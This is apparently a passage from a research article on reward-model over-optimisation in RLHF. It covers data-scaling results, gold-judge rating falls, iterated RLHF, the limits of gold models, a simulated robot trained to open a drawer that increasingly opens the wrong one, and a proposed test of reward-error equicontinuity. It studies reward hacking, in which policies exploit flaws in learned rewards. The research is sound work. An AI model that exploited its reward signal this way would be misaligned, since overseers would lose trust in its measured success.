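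Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With best-of-64, the share of the gain missing from the gold reward fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. If the only error were independent normal noise whose variance shrinks like 1/n, a rough calculation suggests the share should have fallen to about 6% at 80,000 pairs. Either part of the error doesn't average out, as limit error wouldn't, or the error averages out more slowly than in the classical case.

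Raychev and colleagues recorded a clear fall in gold rating. They used a 32-billion-parameter gold judge and rated checkpoints on the Elo scale used in chess. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the learned rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. A fall of that size means the gold judge would prefer the earlier checkpoint's stories about 85% of the time. The gold rating also varied a lot between checkpoints (it was 577 at step 450), so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

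Higher average accuracy also did not always make their judges safer to optimise against. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies they trained had a lower peak in seven of eight matched settings. A judge taken partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the finished judge at 82.3%. Both results are consistent with the coverage bound, because a policy's stories soon stop resembling the fixed set.

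Collecting fresh comparisons reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula implies that splitting a search into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds β·√K·log k to the final gold score, where √K is the total distance over all rounds. Each extra round should therefore add less than the one before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO, mostly with eight random seeds, collecting new gold labels on the current policy's responses each time. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and most methods gained little after the third. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but some over-optimisation remained with every method they tried. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*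 (2026) reports a less encouraging result, in which a reward model that predicted only a score was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, even though each update had corrected it.

### What a gold model can't show

A gold model is also a learned reward and has its own errors. If the reward model being optimised shares those errors, a search can exploit them and the gold score will keep rising. This is most likely when the two models are closely related, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where every model came from the GPT-3 series. Gao and colleagues also point out that their method leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. For both reasons, the experiments probably understate limit error.

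Raychev and colleagues report that their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but that nobody checked it on the policies' own stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. When they used a different, larger model to compare the best policies from the two kinds of judge, the apparent winners took only 42 of 80 comparisons. Wang and colleagues validated their judges better. They used gold models from two model families and checked them against judges from a third, which agreed on about 86% of pairs.

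In some tasks, true success can be measured directly. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that watches video, and read the outcome from the simulator. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on true task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the over-optimisation.

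Under the KL-penalised formula, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the ones it replaces, which explains the pattern. Most early failures achieved little and scored low, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced them. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task the robot would exploit. The rate of stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

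### How to measure equicontinuity

None of these experiments measures equicontinuity, which concerns how the error varies between neighbouring policies when someone refits the reward model from scratch on new data. The experiments track one reward model, or a handful, along the path of a search.

The plain condition hardly needs testing, because it holds whenever learned rewards are bounded. The condition in doubt is the magnified version, for √n(Ĵ − J̄), which the local regret bound needs. With a gold model to supply labels, a test could work like this:

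1. Choose the policies before drawing any comparisons. Take checkpoints from a search against a separate reward model, and add close neighbours of each, at several distances δ.
2. Draw 20 independent sets of n comparisons and fit a reward model to each.
3. For every pair of neighbouring policies, find the difference in learned value under each of the 20 models, and subtract the average difference.
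4. For each δ, record the largest remainder among pairs no further apart than δ, and multiply it by √n.
5. Repeat with n = 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000.

If the magnified condition holds, the result should stay bounded as n grows and shrink towards zero as δ does. At a fixed δ, a remainder of 0.08 at the smallest n should fall to about 0.04 and then 0.02 as n grows. If it stayed at 0.08, the local regret bound would have no basis. The same fits would also help separate the other errors. The spread of the 20 learned values at one policy measures estimation error. If a gap between their average and the gold value persists as n grows, that suggests limit error.

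Existing work covers parts of this. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) scored the same responses with ten independently trained reward models and found an average variance above 4, which constant offsets between the models couldn't explain. But those models shared one dataset, so their disagreement comes from randomness in training, not from which comparisons were sampled. Bukharin and colleagues measure disagreement among models trained on different splits of the data or from different seeds, which is closer to step 2, but they use it to flag unusual responses and don't compare neighbouring policies.

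Compute isn't much of an obstacle for small models. Wang and colleagues trained 39 reward models, on up to 80,000 pairs each, in 33 GPU-hours, so the 60 fits above would probably take under 100 GPU-hours. Choosing the policies is harder. A finite list can reveal a failure but can't prove that the condition holds everywhere, because the worst pair may not be on it. Adding policies from a search for responses on which two reward models disagree most would make the test harder to pass, provided those two models aren't among the 20.
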